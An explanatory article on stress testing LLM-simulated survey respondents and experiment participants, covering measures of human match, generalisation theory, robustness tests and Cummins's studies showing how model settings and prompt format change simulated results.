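# Stress testing simulated people: how changes of wording, context and experimental design show where language-model simulations stop matching human behaviour

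## What simulated agents are, and why matching known results is not enough

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Social scientists give the model a role and a situation, ask it to respond as a person in that position would, for example by filling in a questionnaire, and treat the output as a stand-in for human data. A model used this way is a *simulated agent*. A set of simulated agents that replaces or supplements a human sample is a *silicon sample*, a term that the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced in 2023. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, describes silicon samples as synthetic datasets "intended to stand in for human respondents". In this literature, "agent" means a stand-in for a person, not software that books flights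 or writes code for a user.

Some researchers put language models through human experiments to learn how the models themselves behave. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) distinguishes this work from attempts to model people. The distinction affects what counts as failure, because a model that behaves unlike any human is a finding for someone studying AI but an error for someone who wants to know what voters think.

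### One prompt, three roles

Researchers set up a simulated agent mainly through the prompt, the written instruction that the model receives. Suppose a researcher writes: "You are a 46-year-old nurse. You live in Ohio, rent your home and vote in most elections." If the prompt continues, "How warmly do you feel toward labour unions, from 0 to 100?", the model answers as a survey respondent. If it continues, "You have $20. You may give any part of it to a stranger, who has no say in the matter. How much do you give?", the model plays the *dictator game*, a standard economics experiment on generosity. To simulate a society, the researcher adds a description of a town and a record of what the nurse did yesterday, asks what she does next, and passes the reply to other agents, who respond in turn. Running the same prompt with hundreds of different personal descriptions produces a silicon sample.

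Studies differ mainly in how much they tell the model about the person. The baseline prompt in *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) contains only "You are a human" and the rules of the game. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee et al. asked ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to adopt personas with demographic and political characteristics and then rate its feelings toward social and political groups. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the polling firm Verasight described each of 1,500 of its own respondents in a paragraph listing their demographic traits and party identity, then asked GPT-4o-mini to predict that person's answers.

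The most detailed descriptions are used for *digital twins*, agents that each copy one particular person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides data for building twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts. In an earlier study, Park and colleagues worked towards simulating societies. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes how they gave agents a memory and routines for planning and reflection, and how the agents showed believable social behaviour in a sandbox world.

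A simulated agent's behaviour depends on the model as well as the description of the person. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which the same text produced significantly different response patterns in different models. The work included a simple test of framing effects, which are changes in people's choices when the same options are worded differently. Economists are expected to show a weaker effect than laypeople, but only one of the models reproduced this difference. A result therefore comes from the whole *configuration*, meaning the model, its settings, the prompt format and the personal details.

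### What people use them for

The most modest use of simulated agents is to prepare for a study with human participants. *UnexpectedParrots* treats simulation as a way to find faults in an experiment before people take it. Jessica, a researcher who writes on the *Statistical Modeling* blog, thinks agents are most promising for exploratory theory building, where they help map the range of effects a study might find, and for piloting, for instance to decide how many participants to recruit. In each case people still take the real study afterwards, so a poor simulation wastes some effort but does little other harm.

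Companies are buying more ambitious simulations. Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion to build "agentic twins" of consumers, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). The pharmacy chain CVS Health had used 400,000 of these twins the previous autumn to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile measured its own accuracy at 85–99%. Political campaigns are also interested in focus groups of synthetic voters, which *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) covers.

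Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs tested the idea against 57 consumer surveys in which 9,300 people had rated personal-care products. Their method reached about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* that the comparison covered answers to hypothetical questions, and that nobody checked what shoppers bought.

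### How researchers measure a match

To measure how well a simulation matches human behaviour, researchers need a *human benchmark*, which is data from people who faced the same condition as the simulated agents. The measures they use to compare the two vary widely, and the choice of measure can make the same simulation look excellent or poor.

Many studies correlate the average human answer to each item with the average simulated answer, which tests whether the two rise and fall together. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which catalogues such checks, lists a study that correlated LLM ratings with people's mean ratings of how typical an example is of its category. The correlation can be perfect even when the answers differ, for example if every simulated average is exactly one point too high.

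The natural quantity for experiments is the *treatment effect*, the difference in average outcome between people who got one version of a situation and people who got another. A simulation can get the direction of an effect right and its size badly wrong, and Jessica complains that replications with LLMs often count the direction alone as success. Madden cites a study by Yeykelis and colleagues that used Claude 3.5 to simulate over 19,000 participants across 133 effects. The simulation reproduced about 76% of the main effects but only 27% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Madden reads the gap as a loss of reliability on more complex or unfamiliar patterns. That may be right, but interactions are also harder to replicate with people because they need larger samples. Some of the gap may therefore have little to do with language models.

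Averages leave out the spread of answers. In a worked example, Manning and Horton imagine eight people who play the dictator game with $20 and offer 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 dollars. The average is $7.50. Eight agents of whom four offer $7 and four offer $8 have the same average, yet half of the people offered $6 or $9 and no agent did. A *distance between response distributions* registers this. One simple version takes the gap between the human share and the simulated share for each possible offer, adds the gaps and halves the sum. Here four gaps of 0.25 give a distance of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

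$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where P(x) is the share of people who give answer x and Q(x) the simulated share. It grows without limit as the simulated share of an answer that people do give approaches zero.

Simulated answers often vary too little. The Pew Research Center compared synthetic surveys with its own polling, and *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. The project's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), reports that the estimates were especially poor for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

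*Negative log-likelihood* measures how well a model predicts individual choices. Before each choice, the model assigns a probability to every option. Its score is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the person then took. Researchers average the score over all choices, and lower is better. With two options, a model that always guesses 50% scores −ln 0.5 = 0.69 whatever people do. A model that always puts 80% on one option scores 0.22 when it is right and 1.61 when it is wrong, so it averages 0.50 if it is right four times in five. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The score for blind guessing also depends on the number of options (with ten it is 2.30), so a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the task.

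Even a perfect simulation would not always match people's answers, because people do not always repeat their own. Studies of digital twins therefore often report relative accuracy, which is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people give the same answers when surveyed again. The interview-based twins of Park and colleagues had a relative accuracy of 85%, with the two human surveys held two weeks apart. For the Twin-2K-500 twins, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an average accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. Both percentages describe the same performance, so a reader who sees only the higher one will probably overestimate the twins' accuracy. More recently, Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a less encouraging study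 in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they were based on.

### Predictive mimicry

Many of the matches between simulated and human behaviour are real. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that LLMs reproduce many well-established behaviours when the decision problem is clearly specified. Manning and Horton count dozens of experiments in which simulated responses closely resemble human ones, including some on studies absent from the model's training data, but they also note that other researchers find the same models to be poor proxies in other settings. Researchers can measure a match only where people have already answered, whereas the customers of a company like Simile want to know how people will respond to products that nobody has seen yet.

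A simulation that matches human results in one setting can be useless in others. In a hypothetical example from Manning and Horton, a model given only the prompt "You are a human" offers $3 or $4 in the $20 dictator game, where people offered $6 to $9. A researcher can easily make the offers match by telling the model to offer a random amount between $6 and $9. But if the stake drops to $5, that instruction requires the agent to give away more than it has, while people in the example offer $1 or $2. A prompt such as "You are self-interested but fair" could plausibly match the human offers in both games, because it describes a motive that applies to a pot of any size.

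Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not rule out the bad prompt. If a researcher chooses the prompt using half of the human offers and tests it on the other half, the random-number instruction still passes, because both halves come from the same $20 game. The data do not distinguish it from the sensible instruction until the game changes.

Madden calls this *predictive mimicry*, meaning that the simulation matches human results by reproducing learned patterns, with no assurance that the match will hold under new conditions. Few researchers would deliberately write so crude a prompt, but Manning and Horton warn that a researcher who tries enough prompts will almost always find one that happens to fit. The fault in that prompt will be harder to see than a pair of dollar figures. Training data alone can have the same effect. Verasight gives the example of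 opinion on Donald Trump, where models can train on thousands of published poll results, and argues that they perform very poorly on novel questions. Verasight's business is surveying real people, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Jessica, who has no such business, also expects LLMs to be better at filling gaps in existing surveys than at extrapolating to new scenarios.

Madden accepts mimicry when the aim is narrow prediction in a familiar domain, provided that researchers disclose the overlap with past material and run checks outside that domain. It becomes a problem when researchers draw conclusions about new situations, particular subgroups or causes.

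### Centaur

Training a model further on human choices, known as *fine-tuning*, raises a similar worry, since the result may be a general model of behaviour or only a more specialised mimic. The most prominent example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments range from risk-taking and reward learning to moral dilemmas, and the team converted them all to text by hand (Helmholtz Munich, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*). The team adjusted only a small set of added parameters, 0.15% of the size of the original model, and counted errors only on the parts of the text that recorded a human response.

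On held-out participants, Centaur's negative log-likelihood averaged 0.44, against 0.58 for the unmodified Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Those participants had taken part in experiments that Centaur was trained on, so the figures show a match on familiar tasks. Binz and colleagues also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. *Nature* published the work in July 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Most of the people in Psych-101 are educated Westerners from industrialised countries. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that the team wants to remove this limit with a larger dataset.

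### Stress tests and the stress grid

The $5 game is a small *stress test*, a deliberate change to a simulation to check whether it still matches human behaviour. Researchers can change the wording, the context or the experimental design. For the nurse with $20, a change of wording replaces "How much do you give?" with "What amount do you transfer to the other person?" A change of context makes the other person a close friend instead of a stranger. A change of design alters the game itself. Lowering the stake to $5 is a small change of this kind. A drastic one is switching to a public goods game, in which three people with $5 each put as much as they like into a pot that the experimenter triples and divides equally among them.

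People should offer about the same amount after the rewording, so it is a *meaning-preserving change*. Most people would presumably give more to a friend, so changing the recipient is a *meaning-changing change*, and the researcher should write down the expected direction before running it. Stability alone is weak evidence of a good simulation, because an agent that offers $7 under every condition would look robust to rewording but miss the effect of friendship. A good simulation has *selective robustness*, which means that its answers stay steady under meaning-preserving changes and shift as people's answers do when the meaning changes.

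A *stress grid* is a table that crosses several such changes and gives a result for every combination. Two wordings, two recipients, two stakes and three models make 24 combinations, or *cells*. These need only eight human benchmarks, because each benchmark serves all three models. Testing combinations matters because agents may match people with the new wording at $20 and with the old wording at $5, but not with the new wording at $5. Madden proposes that publications include a grid of *out-of-distribution* conditions, meaning conditions unlike the model's training data or, where outsiders do not know those data, unlike the conditions in which researchers first checked the simulation.

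## What theory says about carrying results over to new settings

Machine-learning researchers say that a model *generalises* when it performs well on data that it did not see in training. Learning theory gives good reasons to expect this when the new data come from the same source as the old. A model fitted to the dictator-game offers of 1,000 randomly chosen Ohio nurses should do about as well on another 1,000 chosen the same way, because a pattern that held in the first group probably holds in the second. This reasoning does not cover a game with a different stake, or nurses in Osaka. A simulation would be most useful in such cases, so it matters how similar the new data have to be to the old, and in what respect.

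### Similar text and similar meaning

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that this training helps models generalise to similar token sequences, but does not guarantee that they will generalise to situations with similar meanings. Social scientists need models to do the latter because they want to know how people would behave in a new experiment.

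Two prompts can have similar wording but describe different situations, or the reverse. In the dictator game, the nurse divides $20 with a stranger "who has no say in the matter". Replacing "no say" with "a say" changes one word but turns the game into something closer to bargaining, where the stranger may refuse a low offer. Translating the original prompt into Portuguese changes nearly every token but leaves the game the same. If a model's answers depend on how similar the texts are, the model will react too little to the first change and perhaps too much to the second.

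Schröder and colleagues point to failures of this kind. Most language models have treated the opposites "good" and "bad" as very similar. Hu and colleagues altered stories from tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else believes. When they made a container transparent, so that a character could see what was inside, models failed to account for the change and gave absurd answers. Schröder's team also found evidence of such failures in its own experiment with reworded moral scenarios.

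The argument shows that success isn't guaranteed, which is weaker than showing that models will fail. Models also convert tokens into internal representations, where two prompts with no words in common can end up close together. Schröder and colleagues themselves note that larger models make fewer mistakes over negation, and it is hard to see why size would help much if models responded only to surface wording.

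### Van Rooij's proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim. They offer a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly produce a human-like system by learning from observations of human behaviour, and they conclude that any system built in the near future is at best a "decoy".

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, present or future. Her data are free of error and consist of pairs, each a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, drawn from a distribution D. She looks for a program A, no longer than some limit K, that picks humanly possible behaviours slightly more often than a random guess would. If B is the set of all behaviours and B_s the set that people might show in situation *s*, the program must satisfy

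$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

Here *n* measures the length of the description a situation needs, and the margin ε(n) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed *d*. If people might do any 4 of 16 possible things, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and a model that was consistently right 26% of the time would be enough. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of success. Schröder and colleagues summarise the theorem as ruling out a model that responds like people to all possible inputs, but according to the theorem, even a model that meets this far lower standard is out of reach.

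The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short program exists that predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They must find out which is true. In 2022 Hirahara proved this intractable, meaning that the time needed grows unmanageably as the problem gets larger, though the result rests on an unproved assumption that most computer scientists accept. Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could feed it the labelled examples as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would exist, and if repeated attempts failed, almost certainly none would. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible,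 so no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the step where the labelled examples stand in for human behaviour. The proof requires Ingenia's method to work on any data that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns no human would produce, even though the method only had to work on data about people. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, a record of people's chess moves reflects the rules of chess. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on arbitrary patterns. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones, although they can.

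The objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. It does not show that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. One could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour must be unlearnable because people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper. Guerzhoy doubts that people actually carry out arbitrary algorithms. Learning may also be easier if the data include the intermediate steps written on the paper. If the data omit them, the task may be unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

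Even a sound version of the theorem would help a survey researcher little. It describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and van Rooij and colleagues allow that the problem may be solvable for very simple ones. But it gives no way to tell whether a particular questionnaire is simple enough. Their practical advice, however, does not depend on the proof. They observe that systems often look human-like in loose tests but not in rigorous ones.

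### The order of simulated respondents

Other researchers have studied whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) studied *in-context learning*, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Suppose a researcher has yes-or-no answers from 50 people and asks a model to supply the 51st. She adds that answer to the prompt, asks for the 52nd, and continues to the 100th.

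If the people arrived in random order, the order carries no information, and statisticians call the data *exchangeable*. A forecaster who treats them that way must satisfy the *martingale property*:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) \;=\; p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n}),$$

where Z_{1:n} stands for the *n* answers already observed and *k* is any positive whole number. Given the same 50 real answers, the forecast for respondent 51 must equal the forecast for respondent 100. To reach respondent 100 the model has to invent 49 answers on the way, and since invented answers contain no new information about people, they should not move the forecast on average.

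A made-up case shows how a model can break the rule. Ana and Ben have identical descriptions, and after the 50 real answers the model gives whoever comes next a 60% chance of saying yes. A yes from that person raises the following person's chance to 70%, and a no lowers it to 50%. If Ana comes first, her forecast is 60%. If she comes after Ben, her forecast averaged over his possible answers is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62, or 62%, although only her place in the queue has changed. A coherent model can also learn from Ben's answer. For example, it could move to 62% after a yes and 57% after a no, because 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.60.

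A drift of two percentage points hardly matters, but it can build up over a long sequence. Falck and colleagues describe a drug company that pauses a trial after 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the remaining results before deciding whether to continue. If the model violates the martingale property, its predictions can depend on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, although the trial's design makes the order irrelevant.

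They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, comparing each with a standard Bayesian model. Given 50 simulated coin flips and asked to continue for another 25, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. They left that range more often when they continued for 100 flips. We should expect any approximate method to deviate sometimes over long sequences, since a model with a 1% chance of deviating at each step has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. But the models also failed some shorter tests. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated within 50 steps, as did both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a task about symptoms and diagnoses written in ordinary language.

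Madden, who introduced this work to social scientists, takes it as evidence that training a model to follow instructions generally makes its forecasts less coherent. The coin-flip results fit that interpretation, but the bell-curve results do not, because the one model that did not clearly fail that test had received such training. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Researchers can run the same test on any model that they can sample repeatedly.

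The problem arises only when simulated respondents share a prompt, so a researcher can avoid it by questioning each agent separately, as Madden recommends. Passing the test also would not show that a model resembles people. A model that forecasts a 60% chance of yes for every respondent, whatever the earlier ones answered, satisfies the martingale property even if only 30% of real people say yes.

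### The case for expecting more

The theory of *implicit Bayesian inference* gives more reason for hope. According to Xie and colleagues, whose work Madden summarises, a model uses its prompt to infer a hidden concept behind it and then continues with text that fits that concept. From the nurse's description and the rules of the game, it might infer something like "a person of modest means sharing a windfall". That concept would apply to $5 as readily as to $20, even if the model's training data included no $5 game. On this account the wording is only evidence of the concept, so a model could generalise by meaning even though it receives only text.

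Falck and colleagues' results count against the strict version of the theory, in which the model updates its forecasts exactly as Bayes' rule requires. They still allow a looser version, in which the model infers roughly the right concept but updates imprecisely. The ability to infer the concept may also fade as training continues. Madden cites controlled experiments by Panwar and colleagues in which models first learned to generalise as an ideal Bayesian would, but later relied on memorised data.

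Others emphasise the amount and variety of training. According to the essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, scale and rich experience can fundamentally change how a system generalises, so the best solution to a toy problem may not be the best one at scale. If this is right, the failures of small models trained on narrow data are a poor guide to how large, broadly trained ones will behave. The preprint behind the essay, *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), argues that cognitive scientists need more naturalistic experiments if their findings are to generalise.

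Broad training can also turn what looks like *extrapolation* (going beyond known cases) into *interpolation* (filling gaps between them). If a model's training data covers dictator games with stakes of $1, $10 and $100, predicting behaviour at a $5 stake is interpolation. A situation can still be new when every part of it is familiar. The training data may cover small stakes, close friends and public goods games separately, but not close friends playing a public goods game for small stakes.

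### What counts as out-of-distribution

A researcher would have to know what a model was trained on to show that a test is out-of-distribution in the strict sense. The companies behind the leading models disclose little about their training data, and the datasets are so large that researchers can rule out hardly any topic. Even a new questionnaire may borrow items from one that has been online for 20 years. With a complete list of the training texts, researchers would still have to decide whether a test must differ from those texts in wording or in meaning to count as out-of-distribution.

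The difficulty arises with Centaur even though part of its training data is public. Anyone can check whether an experiment is in Psych-101, the collection used to fine-tune it, but the underlying model, Llama, had already been trained on a vast body of text that may include published accounts of the same experiment. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) assessed Centaur against the cognitive scientist Allen Newell's criteria for theories of the mind, one of which is robust behaviour in the face of the unknown. They grant that Centaur meets this criterion but add that this is "hard to judge", because they know of no evidence independent of the training.

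A researcher can still make more modest claims. She can list the wordings, stakes and populations for which she has compared the simulation with people, and say how the new condition differs from all of them. If she collected the human data after the model's training cutoff, she can also rule out that the model memorised her results, although its training data may include similar studies or the theory behind hers.

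Uncertainty about the training data also makes successes harder to interpret than failures. If simulated agents match people in a supposedly new condition, they may have generalised or reproduced something from the training data, but a mismatch means the simulation is wrong in that condition whatever the training data contained.

Schröder and colleagues report an argument by Harding and colleagues that this kind of doubt means researchers must always check simulated results against human data, in which case they could simply use the human data. That seems too strong if a few checks can support conclusions about the conditions between them. If agents match people at $5 and at $20, researchers have fair grounds for trusting the agents at $10, but very little reason to trust them at $500.

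### Tests borrowed from software engineering

Programmers often have to test software without knowing the correct output. *Metamorphic testing* instead checks how outputs relate to each other. A tester may not know how many flights a travel website should find between Oslo and Lima, but she knows that ticking "direct flights only" must not make the list longer. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for testing language software that uses two kinds of comparison. In an *invariance test*, a small change to the input should not change the output. In a *directional test*, a change to the input should move the output in a direction the tester has specified. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) adapts both tests to simulated people. Under its criterion of selective robustness, an agent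 must pass both.

Let f(x) be the probability that an agent answers yes to prompt x. If a change from x to x′ preserves the meaning, the invariance test requires f(x′) to stay close to f(x), allowing for *run-to-run noise*, the variation in results when the same prompt is repeated. If a change from x to x″ alters the meaning, the directional test requires f(x″) − f(x) to have the sign the researcher wrote down beforehand. Both tests bear on the argument of Schröder and colleagues, because a model that responds to wording rather than meaning will tend to fail the invariance test when the rewording is heavy and the directional test when a tiny edit reverses the meaning.

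Suppose a researcher asks the nurse from Ohio, who rents her home, "Should the city limit rent increases to 3% a year?" The reworded question is "Would you favour a 3% annual cap on rises in rent?" For the directional test, the researcher changes the nurse into a landlord who lets out three flats, and predicts that she will support the limit less. The table gives invented results for four agents and for people.

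| | Tenant, original wording | Tenant, reworded | Landlord, original wording | Invariance test | Directional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% yes | 74% yes | 50% yes | | |
| Agent that always says yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass | fail |
| Agent swayed by wording | 75% | 40% | 45% | fail | pass |
| Agent close to people | 75% | 76% | 52% | pass | pass |
| Agent that exaggerates | 100% | 100% | 0% | pass | pass |

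The agent that always says yes gets the best possible result on the invariance test because its answers never change. It fails the directional test for the same reason, since the researcher predicted a fall. Anyone who tested only rewordings would rank it above the agent that comes close to matching people, whose answers change by a percentage point.

The exaggerating agent passes both tests even though its support falls by 100 points where people's falls by 25. Neither test detects this error because neither uses the size of the human response. Greiche and colleagues therefore call selective robustness an internal diagnostic, which does not by itself show that agents behave like people.

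Human data can also show that a researcher was wrong about what should stay the same, since people are subject to framing effects. If support among real tenants dropped to 60% under the second wording, an agent that stayed at 75% would pass the invariance test but would not match the tenants.

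## Experiments that keep the meaning and change the wording, format or settings

A researcher who simulates the nurse from Ohio has to make many choices that add no information about the nurse. She picks a model, sets how much randomness it uses and decides whether to write the nurse's details as a sentence or a list. If the simulated answers reflect how nurses think, any reasonable set of choices should give roughly the same result. Researchers need only one set of human data to test this, because they can compare every variant with it.

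### 252 ways to simulate the same 85 people

Cummins ran such a test with two social psychology scales that 85 people had completed. One has six items and measures belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve. On the other, people rate their gut feelings toward African Americans and toward European Americans, each from 1 to 10, and the score is the difference between the two ratings. A model had to predict all eight answers for each person.

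The test varied the model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt and how the questions were grouped. It used nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. Five ran at four levels of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The other four, all OpenAI reasoning models, ran at low and high reasoning effort. This gave 28 combinations of model and setting. The prompt included either no personal details, age and gender only, or a full demographic profile. It presented the questions all at once, one scale at a time or one item at a time. In total, there were 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations.

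Not all of these changes preserve meaning. A full profile gives the model more information about a person than age and gender do, so it should improve the match. Cummins was asking more broadly whether defensible research choices lead to different conclusions.

The two scales had a correlation of 0.26 in the human data, while the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the settings. Changing the temperature alone could reverse its sign. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given full profiles and one item at a time, produced a correlation of 0.24 at a temperature of 1, close to the human value. With the same set-up, the correlation was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher with only one of these runs could report a positive link between the two attitudes, no link or a negative one.

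Cummins presents the results as a *specification curve*, which social scientists already use to show how much a finding depends on choices made in analysing human data. The researcher runs every combination of choices she considers defensible and plots the results from lowest to highest, usually above a panel that marks the choices behind each point. Readers can then see whether a published figure lies in the middle of the curve or at one end, and whether a single choice accounts for the extremes.

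The curve's shape depends on which configurations the researcher included, so it does not show how likely each result is. The 31 usable configurations at temperature 0, where the model's output has almost no randomness, covered the whole range from −0.40 to 0.78. The range would therefore be the same without the configurations at temperature 1.5, which sometimes produced nonsense.

The simulations were also tested on whether they ranked the 85 people correctly and reproduced the spread of their scores. The ranking was poor throughout, with correlations between real and simulated scores from −0.24 to 0.40 on the just-world scale and from −0.29 to 0.22 on the gut-feelings scale. Fuller profiles did improve the ranking.

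Cummins compared the spread of scores using the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On the just-world scale, the average configuration was off by 19% of the scale's length, compared with 5% between two random halves of the human sample.

Configurations that did well on one criterion did not reliably do well on the others, so a researcher cannot find one good configuration and use it for everything. Those that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale were slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the two scales.

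### The split-half human baseline

The human correlation of 0.26 is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45, so a simulation could produce a correlation fairly far from 0.26 and still match people in general.

To judge how much error to allow for, Cummins used a *split-half baseline*, which divides the people at random into two halves and uses the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. Over 1,000 random splits, the median error was 0.24. Predictions from the simulations had a median error of 0.26. By this measure, a typical configuration was about as informative as a survey of 42 people, which is much better than the range from −0.40 to 0.78 suggests.

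The human half is also easier to beat than it looks, because when one half of a sample has an unusually high correlation, the other tends to have a low one. In one split that Cummins reports, the halves had correlations of 0.165 and 0.357. They differ by 0.19, but a constant guess of 0.26 would be off by only about 0.10 for each half. A simulation can therefore beat the human half without any knowledge of the individuals, provided that its answer happens to fall near 0.26. This probably explains why the configuration that beat the human half most often, in 89% of splits, had no personal details in its prompts.

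The small human sample explains much of the error, but it doesn't explain the disagreement between configurations, because they all simulated the same 85 people. Chance variation in samples of that size would give the simulated correlations a standard deviation of about 0.11, but at temperature 0 their standard deviation was 0.37.

With a larger sample, the baseline can separate a model's errors from human noise. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 simulate residents of the Baltimore area and used the answers to rank 22 new survey questions. They then put the questions to 1,161 real residents. When they ranked the questions by average answer, the rankings from two halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.98. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a half-sample, so nearly all of the shortfall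 came from the model.

When the questions were ranked by how much full-time workers and unemployed people differed, agreement was only 0.55 between the two halves and 0.51 between the model and a half. That left little room for a better model to score higher. Without the baseline, a reader would probably take 0.71 as a better result than 0.51.

### A published result, rerun 66 ways

Cummins's second study revisited the 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues that introduced the term "silicon sample". In one of that paper's experiments, Argyle's team gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to all but one of a set of questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies survey and had it fill in the missing answer. The questions covered demographics, church attendance, patriotism and politics. For each pair of questions, the team calculated Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of answers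 are linked on a scale from 0 to 1. They then checked whether the pairs that were strongly linked among real people were also strongly linked in the simulation.

In the original simulation, the correlation between the human and simulated values of V was 0.72. Cummins repeated the procedure for 500 of the respondents with four newer models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three prompt styles and two amounts of background information. Of the 66 configurations, 53 gave usable results. Their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 with a median of 0.58, so the original correlation was in the upper part of the range.

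Thirteen configurations were unusable because models refused to guess a respondent's race, gender or age. With those three questions removed, all 66 were usable and the range of correlations widened to between 0.01 and 0.86. Before the removal, the highest correlation was 0.84, but refusals left that configuration with complete answers for fewer than 100 people. Among configurations with complete answers for at least 100, the highest was 0.78.

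That top configuration used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full background information. In the first study, similar settings ranked only at the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation between the two scales. Few researchers would have chosen these settings in advance. Newer models were no better overall.

One remedy is to choose the configuration on one part of the human data and test it on the rest. Cummins tried this in both studies. In the first, the configuration that best matched one half of the people gave a correlation of 0.169, where the human value was 0.165. On the other half it gave −0.02, where the human value was 0.357. In the second study, the chosen configuration scored 0.877 on the first half and 0.804 on the second. The human sample in the first study was probably too small for choosing a configuration, because with over 200 configurations and about 42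 people, some configuration will match closely by luck.

Both studies concern survey answers, and Cummins warns against assuming that the same choices matter as much in simulations where agents interact.

### Rewording the instructions

The large effects of format first became well known from tasks with right answers. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changing only the prompt's formatting could move the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model now several generations old, by up to 76 percentage points. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so comparing two models on a single format could be unfair to either.

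Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 classic human experiments for language models. They scored each simulation by the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion (a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect). They then wrote three versions of a prompt that assigns the model a role and a demographic profile. The versions began "You are participating", "Imagine you are a person" and "You have been recruited". They also differed in their task instructions and in whether the profile was a bulleted list, a running sentence or an indented block.

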